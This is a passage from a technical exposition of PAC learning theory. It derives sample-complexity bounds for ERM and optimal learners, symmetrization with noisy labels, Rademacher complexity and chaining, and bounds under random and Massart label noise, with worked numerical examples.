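A formula with n on one side makes the dependence on ε visible. A logarithm lies below each of its tangent lines, so ln n ≤ an − ln a − 1 for every a > 0. With a = ε·ln 2/(4d), the term in n on the right side becomes n/2, which we can move to the left. After rounding a constant up, it is enough to have

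n ≥ (4/ε) · [d·log₂(12/ε) + log₂(2/δ)].

This gives a sample size of 2,976 in the worked case, somewhat more than direct substitution gives. It shows that ERM needs at most on the order of (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples.

### The optimal order

Every learner needs at least order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. The term ln(1/δ)/ε comes from a pair of classifiers that disagree only on a region of probability slightly above ε. The learner cannot tell which of them is the target until an example falls in that region, and all n examples miss it with probability about (1 − ε)^n.

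The term d/ε comes from a distribution on d inputs that C shatters. One input has most of the probability, and the other d − 1 share a probability of 4ε. Since every labeling is possible, the learner can't infer the labels of unseen inputs from those it has seen. A learner that has missed half of the rare inputs mislabels about half of those, for an error of about ε. Seeing more than half of the rare inputs takes on the order of d/ε examples.

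For the worked case, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε is about 130, but this expression omits a constant factor, so it gives an order of growth rather than a sample size. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) lists two explicit lower bounds, both far below 130. The first, ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ), shows that at least 27 examples are necessary here. The second, (d − 1)/(32ε), requires δ ≤ 0.01, and even then it would give only 3. The known constants therefore leave a wide gap between the necessary and sufficient sample sizes, although their orders of growth differ only by the factor ln(1/ε) on d.

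### Where the extra logarithm comes from

In the proof, the logarithm comes from the union bound over (2en/d)^d labelings. Written as a power of 2, this count has an exponent containing d·log₂(n/d), and n/d is roughly 1/ε. Some ERM rules do need the logarithm, whereas with the overlapping thresholds earlier, the extra factor came only from slack in the proof.

Let C contain every classifier that outputs 1 on at most ten inputs, so d = 10. Let D be uniform over 99 inputs, and let the target output 0 on all of them, so every training label is 0. Consider an ERM rule that outputs 1 on ten inputs it has not seen, if that many remain. It makes no training mistakes, but its clean error is 10/99, just above ε = 0.1. Its error falls below ε only once it has seen at least 90 of the 99 inputs. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which the last few coupons take the longest to find. After 227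 examples, 9.9 inputs are still missing on average, so the rule fails about half the time. In general, such a rule needs about (d/ε)·ln(1/ε) examples.

Another ERM rule for the same class outputs 1 only on inputs that had label 1 in the training sample. In this example it makes no mistakes. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, call it the Closure algorithm and note that it reaches the optimal order for every class closed under intersection. So whether the logarithm appears can depend on how ERM breaks ties.

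Better tie-breaking does not always help. Suppose we change the class so that every classifier outputs 1 on *exactly* ten inputs, and add ten inputs to the domain that D never produces. The target outputs 1 on those ten and 0 on the 99 others. A proper learner, which always outputs a classifier in C, must choose ten inputs to label 1. Only the ten that D never produces are safe, but the learner cannot distinguish them from inputs that have merely not occurred yet. An improper learner can output the classifier that is 0 everywhere, which has no error. *Proper vs Improper Quantum PAC learning* (2024) uses the coupon collector calculation to separate the two kinds of learner. Bousquet and colleagues report that for every d there is a class on which all proper learners need order (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples.

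They also show that, under general conditions, a proper learner can achieve the optimal dependence on ε exactly when the dual Helly number is finite. This is the smallest k such that, whenever no classifier in C fits a set of labelled inputs, some k or fewer of those examples already conflict. With thresholds, a conflict in a finite sample always comes down to two examples, a 1 to the left of a 0. In the class with exactly ten 1s, no classifier labels all 109 inputs 0, but it takes 100 of these examples to produce a conflict. Bousquet and colleagues also studied halfspaces, which label points by the side of a line or plane on which they lie. They proved that the support vector machine, which chooses the separating boundary with the widest gap, reaches the optimal order for this class, answering a question Vapnik and Chervonenkis raised in 1974.

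A guarantee that covers every ERM rule depends on a different quantity, the star number. Take a classifier in C and a set of inputs, and suppose that for each input, some other classifier in C disagrees with the first on that input and no other in the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, explain that all ERM rules avoid the logarithm if the star number is finite. For thresholds it is 2, because only the two inputs nearest the cut-off, one on each side, can change label alone. This fits the direct calculation, 2(1 − ε)^n, which contained no logarithm. For halfspaces in the plane the star number is infinite, because a line can separate any one of finitely many points on a circle from the rest. Some ERM rules for halfspaces therefore incur the logarithm, though the support vector machine does not.

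The problem arises only with realizable data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts that ERM already attains the optimal order in the agnostic setting.

### Learners that remove the logarithm

The general remedy is to train several classifiers on different parts of the sample and combine their predictions by vote. This works because classifiers trained on separate data rarely make the same mistake. Counting labelings cannot explain why voting helps, because a vote of three classifiers can produce more labelings than a single classifier, which weakens the union bound.

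Hans Simon found the key calculation in 2015. Two classifiers are trained on separate blocks of m examples, and the first has clean error p. About pm examples of the second block fall where the first classifier is wrong, and the second classifier fits all of them. By the usual ERM bound, its error rate within that region is of order (d/(pm))·ln(pm/d). Multiplying this rate by p gives the probability that both classifiers are wrong, which is of order (d/m)·ln(pm/d). Since p is at most of order (d/m)·ln(m/d), pm/d is at most of order ln(m/d), so the factor ln(m/d) shrinks to about ln ln(m/d). For m/d = 1,000, it drops from 6.9 to 1.9.

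Hanneke removed the rest by applying this step recursively. His algorithm divides the sample into quarters and makes three recursive calls, all of which subdivide the first quarter further. Each call also uses two of the other three quarters whole. Each call therefore leaves out one quarter, which all the classifiers from the other two calls fit perfectly. By induction, the vote within each call already has error of order d/n (leaving δ aside), so pm/d is a constant and its logarithm no longer grows. The final classifier is a majority vote over about n^0.79 classifiers, which is 729 for n = 4,096 and 59,049 for about a million examples.

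Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, a much older method, also works. Leo Breiman introduced bagging in 1996. It draws random samples with replacement from the training data, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Larsen's theorem requires 18·ln(2n/δ) such samples, each between 2% and 100% of the size of the training set. With δ = 0.05, that is 217 samples for n = 4,096 training examples and 316 for about a million.

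In *Majority-of-Three*, Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) show that a majority vote of three classifiers is enough to remove the logarithm from the error bound. They split the sample into three equal blocks and train the same ERM rule on each. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong. To bound the probability of this overlap, they group inputs by how likely a classifier trained on a random block is to get them wrong. In the group where this probability is about 2^(−i), two independent classifiers both err on a given input with probability about 4^(−i). The ERM bound, applied within the group, limits the group's total probability to order i·2^i·d/n. The group therefore contributes order i·2^(−i)·d/n to the overlap, and summing over all i gives a bound of order d/n.

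This settled the expected error of majority-of-three. Aden-Ali and colleagues also had an error bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but it multiplied d by ln ln(min{n/d, 1/δ}), a factor they conjectured was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in June 2026. They bound the probability that two classifiers both err on all of about ln(1/δ) independent test inputs, which controls both the average overlap between the classifiers' errors and the chance that the overlap is large.

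These proofs rely on independence between parts of the sample, which correctly labelled insertions can destroy.

Hanneke and Wang (2026) return to the swap argument in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*. They fix 2n points, choose the training examples by coin flips, and measure how much information the learned classifier's mistakes on all 2n points reveal about the flips. For ERM, this information is at most the logarithm of the number of labelings, which they bound by d·ln n + 2. They also construct a vote of five learners for which the information is only of order d. The expected clean error is at most twice the expected training error plus 3/n times the information, so the vote achieves the optimal order d/n.

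The optimal order does not yet guarantee small sample sizes. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy prove that majority-of-three has clean error at most 10^7·(d + ln(1/δ))/n. In the worked case, this bound requires 1.3 billion examples, while the bound for plain ERM requires 2,144. With these constants, the ERM formula gives the smaller sample size for every ε above 2^(−2,000,000). The factor of 10^7 comes from the proof technique, and majority-of-three may well do far better than the bound.

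The older one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has a much better constant. It considers all the labelings that C can produce on the n training inputs and the test input. It links two labelings if they differ on exactly one input, and directs the links so that at most d lead away from any labeling. If two labelings fit the training labels, they differ only on the test input, and the algorithm predicts the one their link points to. It is wrong only if this link leads away from the true labeling. Since the n + 1 inputs are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the test input, so the expected clean error is at most d/(n + 1).

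By Markov's inequality, the clean error then exceeds ε with probability at most d/(ε(n + 1)). The worked case needs 1,999 examples, slightly fewer than the swap bound gives for ERM. However, this number grows with 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ), so at δ = 0.005 the algorithm would need 19,999 examples, while ERM needs 2,221. Aden-Ali and colleagues describe classes on which some versions of the algorithm do no better than this 1/δ growth, up to a constant factor.

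## The swap argument when training mistakes are allowed

When labels are noisy, every classifier in C may make mistakes on the training sample, and the zero-mistake bound then doesn't apply. The proof has to show that no classifier in C makes many more mistakes on the second sample than on the training sample, even though both counts may be well above zero.

### Swapping noisy examples

Under random classification noise, each label flips independently, so every labelled example (x, y) is an independent draw from one joint distribution of inputs and labels. The second sample has the same noise, so its examples come from that distribution too. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples, labels included, therefore leaves the joint distribution of all 2n examples unchanged, as with clean data. The same holds for Massart noise, because the flip rate depends only on the example's own input.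 Nowak (2009), in *The Proof of the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) Inequality*, gives the full argument for an arbitrary joint distribution, which also covers labels that follow no rule.

In a swap, each label has to move with its input. If the data are clean with a true threshold of 0.50, and the first pair is 0.12 with label 0 and 0.55 with label 1, swapping only the inputs would give 0.12 the label 1 and 0.55 the label 0. The source never produces either example.

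Goldwasser and colleagues turn noisy labels into a fixed labelling rule. They attach a copy b of the label to each input x and have every classifier ignore b. The label is then a function of the extended input (x, b), so a theorem about fixed labelling rules applies if it doesn't require the rule to be in C. The VC dimension stays the same because no classifier uses b.

This argument requires each label flip to be independent of the other examples. If an adversary edits labels after seeing the sample, a proof can still swap the hidden clean examples, but not the corrupted ones.

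### From pairs to random signs

This example reuses the five pairs from the zero-mistake proof, with a true threshold of 0.50 and a classifier h whose threshold is 0.70. Noise has now flipped the labels of the points 0.30 and 0.91.

| Pair | Training example (label) | Second-sample example (label) | Where h is wrong | Second-sample mistakes minus training mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 (0) | 0.55 (1) | 0.55 | +1, or −1 after a swap |
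| 2 | 0.61 (1) | 0.30 (1, flipped) | Both | 0 |
| 3 | 0.83 (1) | 0.91 (0, flipped) | 0.91 | +1, or −1 after a swap |
| 4 | 0.42 (0) | 0.66 (1) | 0.66 | +1, or −1 after a swap |
| 5 | 0.25 (0) | 0.08 (0) | Neither | 0 |

As drawn, h makes one mistake on the training sample and four on the second sample. Pair 2 puts one mistake in each sample however its coin lands, and pair 5 puts none in either, so neither pair affects the difference between the two counts. Each of the other three pairs contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability. The difference is therefore 3, 1, −1 or −3, with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8.

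Let k be the number of pairs in which h misclassifies exactly one example. Once the pairs are fixed, the difference between h's error counts on the two samples is a sum of k independent signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, this sum is at least t with probability at most e^(−t²/(2k)).

In the zero-mistake proof, all k coin flips had to place the mistake in the second sample, which has probability 2^−k. When training mistakes are allowed, the second sample only needs noticeably more mistakes than the training sample, and a difference of about √k is common by chance. With k = 100, the second sample gets all the mistakes with probability 2^−100, but it gets at least 10 more than the training sample about 18% of the time. Chance differences in mistake rates can be as large as about 1/√n, so detecting a gap of ε takes about 1/ε² examples instead of 1/ε.

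### The additive bound

Suppose the noisy error of some classifier differs from its training mistake rate by more than ε. Its mistake rate on the second sample has variance at most 1/(4n), so by Chebyshev's inequality it is within ε/2 of the noisy error with probability at least 1/2 when n ≥ 2/ε². The mistake counts on the two samples then differ by at least εn/2. As before, this step doubles the probability bound and halves ε.

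For one classifier and fixed pairs, Hoeffding's inequality in both directions bounds the probability of such a difference by

2e^(−(εn/2)²/(2k)) = 2e^(−ε²n²/(8k)) ≤ 2e^(−nε²/8),

because k is at most n. There are at most Π(2n) patterns of mistakes, with noisy labels as with clean ones. The union bound and the factor of 2 give the additive bound:

P(some classifier's noisy error and training mistake rate differ by more than ε) ≤ 4Π(2n)·e^(−nε²/8).

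This is the 1971 bound of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, proved with random signs instead of permutations. When n is below 2/ε², the right side exceeds 1, so the bound holds trivially and the condition on n can be dropped. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Symmetrization. Pessimistic VC inequality* gives this version of the proof. The last step is pessimistic because it replaces k with n even for classifiers that rarely err.

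To apply the bound to ERM, we use it with ε/2. If every classifier's training rate is within ε/2 of its noisy error, the ERM classifier's noisy error is at most its training rate plus ε/2. Its training rate is no higher than that of the classifier in C with the lowest noisy error, which is at most that error plus ε/2. The ERM classifier's noisy error is therefore within ε of the lowest in C. With d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, as before, this takes about 408,000 examples, compared with 2,144 for clean data. The guarantee covers only noisy error, and a guarantee about clean error takes more examples as η approaches 1/2.

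### The multiplicative bound

A classifier that makes few mistakes has few pairs with exactly one mistake, so replacing k with n wastes most of the bound's strength. We cannot simply leave k in, because it varies from classifier to classifier and depends on the unseen second sample. The solution is to compare the second-sample rate with a multiple of the training rate. For every α > 0, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

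P(some classifier's second-sample mistake rate is at least (1 + α) times its training rate plus ε) ≤ Π(2n)·e^(−2αεn/(2 + α)²).

The swap argument must allow training mistakes to cover hostile test examples when the training labels are noisy. Working directly with the random signs gives a better exponent, with 4α in place of the published 2α.

Fix the pairs and a classifier. Let a be the number of single-mistake pairs whose mistake lands in the training sample, and b the number whose mistake lands in the second sample, so a + b = k. Pairs with two mistakes add equally to both counts. Since the event multiplies the training count by 1 + α, they only make it harder to satisfy, and we can ignore them. The event then requires

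b ≥ (1 + α)a + εn.

Let S = b − a, the sum of the k signs. Substituting a = (k − S)/2 and b = (k + S)/2 and rearranging gives

S ≥ (αk + 2εn)/(2 + α).

By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most

exp(−(αk + 2εn)² / (2k(2 + α)²)).

For any two numbers, (u + v)² ≥ 4uv. With u = αk and v = 2εn, the squared term is at least 8αkεn. The k cancels, which leaves

exp(−4αεn/(2 + α)²).

If k is zero the event cannot happen at all. The union bound over patterns then gives Π(2n)·e^(−4αεn/(2 + α)²).

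The published proof loses the factor of 2 in one step. It splits the 2n points at random into two halves, then bounds the number of mistakes in the training half as if its points had been drawn with replacement. This bound is valid but loose, because the number of mistakes has only about half as much variance when half the points are drawn without replacement. For example, with α = 1, εn = 6 and 12 single-mistake pairs, the event requires at least 10 of the 12 mistakes to land in the second sample, which has probability 1.9%. The bound with 4α gives 6.9%, and the published bound gives 26%.

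The exponent is largest at α = 2, where the bound is Π(2n)·e^(−εn/2). A larger α makes the event rarer, so this bound also holds for every α above 2. The zero-mistake bound for two samples, Π(2n)·2^(−εn), is roughly Π(2n)·e^(−0.69εn). Allowing some training mistakes therefore only reduces the exponent from about 0.69εn to 0.5εn, as long as the guarantee can multiply those mistakes by a constant factor.

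A multiplicative bound also exists for the error on the source itself. Goldwasser and colleagues use a form from Blumer and colleagues that has a factor of 2 on the training rate and fails with probability at most 8Π(2n)·e^(−εn/16). The table gives the sample sizes for d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Guarantee for every classifier in C | Failure probability at most | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error at most ε if it makes no mistakes on clean training data | 2Π(2n)·2^(−εn/2) | 2,144 |
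| Second-sample rate below twice the training rate plus ε | Π(2n)·e^(−4εn/9) | 1,589 |
| Noisy error at most ε or twice the training rate, whichever is larger | 8Π(2n)·e^(−εn/16) | 15,249 |
| Noisy error within ε of the training rate | 4Π(2n)·e^(−nε²/8) | 89,880 |

With the published exponent, the second row would need 3,538 examples.

α should shrink as the training rate grows, because doubling a rate of 1% does little harm but doubling a rate of 30% makes the guarantee nearly useless. If the training rate is τ, we can keep the second-sample rate below τ + t by setting α = t/(2τ) and replacing ε with t/2. When α is small, the exponent is about t²n/(4τ), so the sample size grows with τ/t². When τ is far below t, the sample size grows with 1/t. The multiplicative bound therefore covers the whole range from clean data, which needs on the order of 1/t examples, to very noisy data, which needs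 on the order of 1/t². Since α must be fixed before the sample is drawn, a full proof applies the bound to a short list of values of α and adds up the failure probabilities.

### Rademacher complexity

The proofs so far use the random signs to bound a probability. We can also average over them, which gives a measure of how flexible a class is on a given sample. Write the labels as −1 and +1, and let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent fair signs, known as Rademacher variables. The Rademacher complexity of C on inputs x₁, …, xₙ is

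R = (1/n)·E[max over h in C of Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)],

where the expectation is over the signs. If we treat the signs as labels, the sum equals n minus twice the number of mistakes h makes on them. So R is 1 minus twice the average mistake rate of ERM on coin-flip labels. It is 1 if the class shatters the sample and 0 if the class has only one classifier. On two inputs, thresholds fit three of the four sign patterns perfectly and make one mistake on the fourth. Their average mistake rate is 1/8, so R = 3/4.

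Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, sets out the link to learning. Averaging over the second sample and the swaps bounds the expected value of the largest gap between training rate and noisy error by

(2/n)·E[max over h of Σ σᵢ·1{h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ}],

where the indicator is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. It equals (1 − yᵢh(xᵢ))/2. The constant part averages to zero, and what remains is (1/n)·E[max over h of Σ (−σᵢyᵢ)h(xᵢ)]. Whatever the label yᵢ is, −σᵢyᵢ is again a fair sign, so this is just the expected Rademacher complexity. The labels have dropped out, and noise has no effect on this part of the bound.

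Changing one example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier has noisy error at most its training rate plus E[R] plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). A union bound over labelings gives R ≤ √(2 ln Π(n)/n). In the worked case, about 20,600 examples are enough for a gap of at most 0.1, compared with 89,880 from the additive bound. Most of the saving comes from working with averages, because the expected second-sample rate is exactly the noisy error and ε does not have to be halved.

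The union bound still leaves a factor of ln(n/d). Chaining, which Michel Talagrand used in 1994 to obtain the optimal order for ERM, removes it. Two labelings that differ on only a few points have almost the same signed sum, but the union bound treats them as unrelated. Chaining approximates each labeling in stages, so that the approximation at stage j differs from the labeling on at most a fraction 2^−j of the points. The labeling's signed sum is then the sum of the signed sums of the corrections made at each stage. At stage j the logarithm of the number of possible corrections is of order dj, and each correction changes about 2^−j·n points, so the largest signed sum is of order √(2^−j·n·dj). These terms shrink quickly with j, so their total is of order √(dn). Dividing by n gives R of order √(d/n), so ERM needs order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples.

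Chaining gives a bound of better order than the plain union bound but with a large constant, as with the optimal learners for clean data. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) derives an explicit chaining bound of 60√(d/n). The union bound is smaller until n exceeds d·e^1799.

Zou studies partial classifiers, for which the labels do not drop out. A partial classifier may be undefined on some inputs, and an undefined output always counts as a mistake. Such classifiers can express, for example, the assumption that no data lies close to the boundary. The class of all partial classifiers that output either 1 or nothing has VC dimension 0, because it never outputs 0 and so shatters no input. If every label is 1, ERM may still choose the classifier defined only on the training inputs, which makes no training mistakes but can be wrong on every new input. An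 undefined output contributes a random sign to the signed sum of mistakes but always contributes −1 to Zou's version of Rademacher complexity, so the two quantities no longer match. Zou bounds this version by order √(d/n) and uses it to build a different learner, which needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples. The best earlier result had an extra factor of ln²(d/ε) on d.

### How the best error affects the sample size

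No learner can improve on order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples when the labels may be very noisy. The d/ε² term comes from a case where D is spread evenly over d inputs that C shatters, and each input's label is 1 with probability either 1/2 + 2ε or 1/2 − 2ε. Guessing the less likely label on a quarter of the inputs raises the noisy error by ε. Finding the more likely label of one input takes order 1/ε² examples of it, as with flips of a slightly biased coin, so d inputs take order d/ε² examples.

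In this example even the best classifier is wrong nearly half the time. Let τ now be the lowest noisy error in C. For small τ, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, showed that ERM is no longer optimal. Its excess error, and that of every other proper learner, can be too large by a factor of √ln(1/τ). They also gave a learner that is optimal for nearly the full range of τ. Mathiasen and colleagues closed the remaining gap in August 2026 with a learner whose noisy error is at most

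τ + 7·10⁸·(√(τ(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. No learner can do better in general, apart from the constant. The sample size has order (d + ln(1/δ))·(τ/ε² + 1/ε), the same dependence on τ as in the multiplicative bound but without the extra logarithm. With τ = ε = 0.01, the second factor is 200, whereas 1/ε² is 10,000.

Their proof uses another form of the swap argument. For each labelled point, a fair coin flip decides whether the label is visible, and ERM fits the visible labels. The number of mistakes ERM makes on the hidden points equals the number it makes on the visible points plus a sum of random signs, which Rademacher complexity bounds. They use this to build a rule that predicts each label from all the others. If the best classifier in C makes m mistakes on the points, the rule makes at most m + 120√(dm) + 7202d.

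The coefficient of 1 on m is essential. A majority vote, which works for clean data, can double the error of the predictors it combines. Doubling an error of order d/n doesn't change its order, but doubling τ would break the guarantee. Mathiasen and colleagues instead average the predictions of rules trained on increasingly long parts of the sample, then use fresh examples to choose the cut-off between 0 and 1. With the constant 7·10⁸, the bound is below 1 in the worked case only for samples of more than nine billion examples, so for now the result mainly establishes the order of the error.

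The factor 1/ε² can also disappear when a fixed rule outside C determines every label. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* shows that whether it does depends on K, the number of inputs in the largest disagreement region between two classifiers in C. For example, the class of classifiers that output 1 on at most ten inputs has K = 20. For thresholds, K is infinite, and learners still need order ln(1/δ)/ε² examples because they may see almost every input only once, which can make the labels from a complicated rule look just like coin flips. If K is finite, a learner can memorise the labels it has seen, and about K^(1/3)/ε examples are enough for fixed d and δ, up to logarithmic factors. Some classes need that many.

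### Priors that swaps leave unchanged

All the bounds above apply equally to every classifier in C. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, want a separate bound for each trained network, because a bound for the whole class is too weak to explain why large networks work well on new data. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over classifiers. A classifier gets a tighter bound if the prior puts more probability on classifiers close to it.

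Normally the prior must be fixed before the data arrive, since otherwise it could put all its probability on whichever classifier fits the sample. Li and Xu prove a version in which the prior may depend on both the training sample and the second sample, provided that swapping the two examples in any pair leaves it unchanged. So the prior may depend on the n pairs, but not on which member of each pair the learner saw. The proof still works because, as before, it fixes the pairs before flipping the coins, so the coin flips don't affect the prior.

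A simple prior of this kind gives equal probability to every labeling that C produces on the 2n points. Each labeling then has probability at least 1/Π(2n), so the theorem bounds the gap by a term of order √(ln Π(2n)/n) plus a small term for δ. This matches the additive bound up to constants. A prior concentrated on fewer labelings gives a smaller bound for those labelings and a larger one for the rest.

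The condition also fits the information measure that Hanneke and Wang use for clean data, because swaps leave a prior unchanged exactly when it does not depend on the coins that choose the training examples. But nobody can compute such a prior in practice, because the second sample exists only in the proof. Li and Xu therefore average over the second sample in their bounds on actual networks and return to a prior independent of both samples.

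## Labels flipped at random

When every label flips independently with the same probability η < 1/2, the additive swap bound controls only the noisy error, but the goal is a small clean error. A simple formula relates the two. Analyzing where classifiers disagree then reduces the required sample size by a factor of about 1/ε.

### Random flips keep the ranking of classifiers

A classifier h with clean error r disagrees with a noisy label in two cases. Either h is wrong and the label is correct, which has probability r(1 − η), or h is right and the label has flipped, which has probability (1 − r)η. Adding these gives

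noisy error = η + (1 − 2η)·clean error.

The target f therefore has noisy error η. Angluin and Laird showed that random flips don't change how classifiers rank by error, and Diochnos points out that this holds even when C contains no perfect classifier. But the gaps between their noisy errors shrink as η grows. At η = 0.2, clean errors of 0 and 0.1 become noisy errors of 0.20 and 0.26. At η = 0.4 they become 0.40 and 0.42, and at η = 1/2 every classifier has noisy error 1/2.

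The formula requires the same flip rate for both labels. Suppose that inputs with true label 0 always arrive correctly labelled, but those with true label 1 arrive labelled 0 with probability 0.6. Most labels in the second group are then wrong, so the classifier that always outputs 0 has a lower noisy error than f, and ERM fails. The data still identify f, because only inputs with true label 1 arrive labelled 1. Diochnos calls noise of this kind, where the flip rate depends on the true label, class-conditional noise. The usual requirement is that the two flip rates add up to less than 1, so one of them may exceed 1/2.

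### The Angluin–Laird bound

Suppose C is finite and contains f, and call a classifier bad if its clean error is at least ε. A bad classifier has noisy error at least η + ε(1 − 2η), while f has noisy error η, so the gap is at least ε(1 − 2η). If every classifier's mistake rate on the sample differs from its noisy error by less than half of ε(1 − 2η), then f makes fewer mistakes on the sample than any bad classifier. ERM therefore chooses a classifier with clean error below ε, though not necessarily f.

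Half the gap is ε(1 − 2η)/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, one classifier's mistake rate is off by this much with probability at most 2e^(−nε²(1−2η)²/2). The union bound multiplies this by |C|, and setting the result to at most δ gives the bound of Angluin and Laird:

n ≥ 2 ln(2|C|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

For the 2^20 disjunctions with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 9,752 examples at η = 0.2 and 87,760 at η = 0.4. ERM doesn't use η, so only the sample size depends on it. Any upper bound on η below 1/2 can replace η in the formula, since a larger value only increases the sample size.

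### Counting only where two classifiers disagree

This proof estimates every mistake rate separately, so it asks for more examples than necessary. Take 1,000 examples, η = 0.2 and a classifier h that disagrees with f on 100 of them. On the other 900, the two make the same mistakes, about 180 each, give or take 12, so this variation doesn't affect which makes fewer mistakes overall. On the 100 where they disagree, f is wrong about 20 times and h about 80 times, each give or take 4. h does at least as well as f only if at least half of these 100 labels flipped, which has probability below 3 × 10^−10.

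To turn this into a sample size, let Xᵢ be +1 if only h is wrong about the i-th label, −1 if only f is wrong, and 0 if they agree. ERM can prefer h to f, or choose it in a tie, only if the sum of the Xᵢ is at most 0. For any s > 0, the quantity e^(−s·ΣXᵢ) is then at least 1, so the probability of this event is at most the expected value of that quantity. The examples are independent, so the expected value is a product of n equal factors:

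1 − r + r·[(1 − η)e^(−s) + ηe^s].

The first part, 1 − r, comes from examples outside the disagreement region. The bracket is smallest when e^s = √((1 − η)/η), where it equals 2√(η(1 − η)). Therefore

P(h makes no more training mistakes than f) ≤ exp(−nr(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))).

At η = 0 this is e^(−nr), the familiar bound for clean data. For other values of η, the factor 1 − 2√(η(1 − η)) is equal to (1 − 2η)²/(1 + 2√(η(1 − η))), which is at least (1 − 2η)²/2. A union bound over the bad classifiers shows that ERM succeeds with

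n ≥ 2 ln(|C|/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η)²).

The sample size now grows with 1/ε, as it does for clean data. Diochnos notes that Laird also derived a bound for random flips with this dependence on ε. The table compares the formulas for the disjunctions, again with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Noise rate η | Angluin–Laird bound | Disagreement-region bound | Same bound with the exact exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,511 | 338 | 169 |
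| 0.1 | 5,485 | 527 | 422 |
| 0.2 | 9,752 | 937 | 843 |
| 0.4 | 87,760 | 8,430 | 8,345 |

The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² remains, and it dominates when η is close to 1/2. It takes about this many tosses to tell whether a coin lands heads with probability η or 1 − η.

### Flip rates that vary with the input

Massart noise flips the label of x with probability η(x), which may be anything up to η. The disagreement-region argument still works, except that the bracket becomes the average of (1 − η(x))e^(−s) + η(x)e^s over the region. Since this expression increases with η(x), we can replace η(x) by its upper bound η. The last two columns of the table therefore also hold for Massart noise.

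The ranking of classifiers does not survive. The excess noisy error of h, meaning its noisy error minus that of f, is now the average over D of a quantity that equals 1 − 2η(x) where h and f disagree and 0 elsewhere. Since 1 − 2η(x) lies between 1 − 2η and 1,

(1 − 2η)·clean error ≤ excess noisy error ≤ clean error.

Suppose one classifier is wrong on 10% of inputs, all with flip rate 0.4, and another is wrong on a different 5%, where labels never flip. Their excess noisy errors are 0.02 and 0.05, so the first has the lower noisy error despite having twice the clean error. This doesn't matter if f is in C, because f still has the lowest noisy error. But if C contains only these two classifiers, ERM will choose the one with the higher clean error given enough data. Under Massart noise, a guarantee about clean error therefore requires C to contain f or a classifier very close to it.

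### Infinite classes

For an infinite class, the proof can deal with the flips first and the inputs afterwards. Fix the training inputs, so that only the flips are random. If a labeling differs from f's on t of the inputs, it makes no more mistakes than f with probability at most (4η(1 − η))^(t/2), by the calculation above. The class produces at most Π(n) labelings of the inputs. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the ERM classifier disagrees with f on at most

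2 ln(2Π(n)/δ) / ln(1/(4η(1 − η)))

training inputs. The denominator is at least (1 − 2η)², so this number is of order (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/(1 − 2η)².

The second step measures mistakes against the correct labels, so the noise does not affect it. By the multiplicative bound, except with probability at most 8Π(2n)·e^(−εn/16), every classifier in C has clean error at most the larger of ε and twice the fraction of training inputs on which it disagrees with f. It is enough for this failure probability to be at most δ/2 and for the number of disagreements from the first step to be at most εn/2.

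With d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, these two conditions require about 15,400 examples at η = 0.2 and about 104,000 at η = 0.4. The additive swap bound, with ε(1 − 2η) in place of ε, would require about 1.2 million and 13 million, respectively. The argument also covers Massart noise, because the first step requires only that labels flip independently, each with probability at most η.

Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, obtained a better order. They showed that if 1 − 2η is larger than √(d/n), the expected excess noisy error of ERM is at most a constant times

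(d/(n(1 − 2η)))·(1 + ln(n(1 − 2η)²/d)).

Dividing by 1 − 2η turns this into a bound on expected clean error, so the sample size has order d·ln(1/ε)/(ε(1 − 2η)²). The two-step proof also has the noise rate inside its logarithm, which makes the logarithm too large when η is near 1/2. If 1 − 2η is below √(d/n), the limit on the flip rate no longer improves the bound, which is of order √(d/n), as for arbitrary noise.

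The order d/(n(1 − 2η)²) for clean error comes from comparing how many more mistakes a classifier h makes than f, on average, with how much that difference varies by chance. If h has clean error r, it disagrees with f on about rn examples, and on average it makes at least (1 − 2η)rn more mistakes on the noisy labels. The difference varies by about √(rn) for a single h, and by up to about √(drn) across a class of VC dimension d. A classifier can make fewer mistakes than f only if this variation is at least as large as the average difference, so r is at most about d/(n(1 − 2η)²). Massart and Nédélec make this rigorous with an inequality of Talagrand's that lets the bound on the variation depend on the distance from f.

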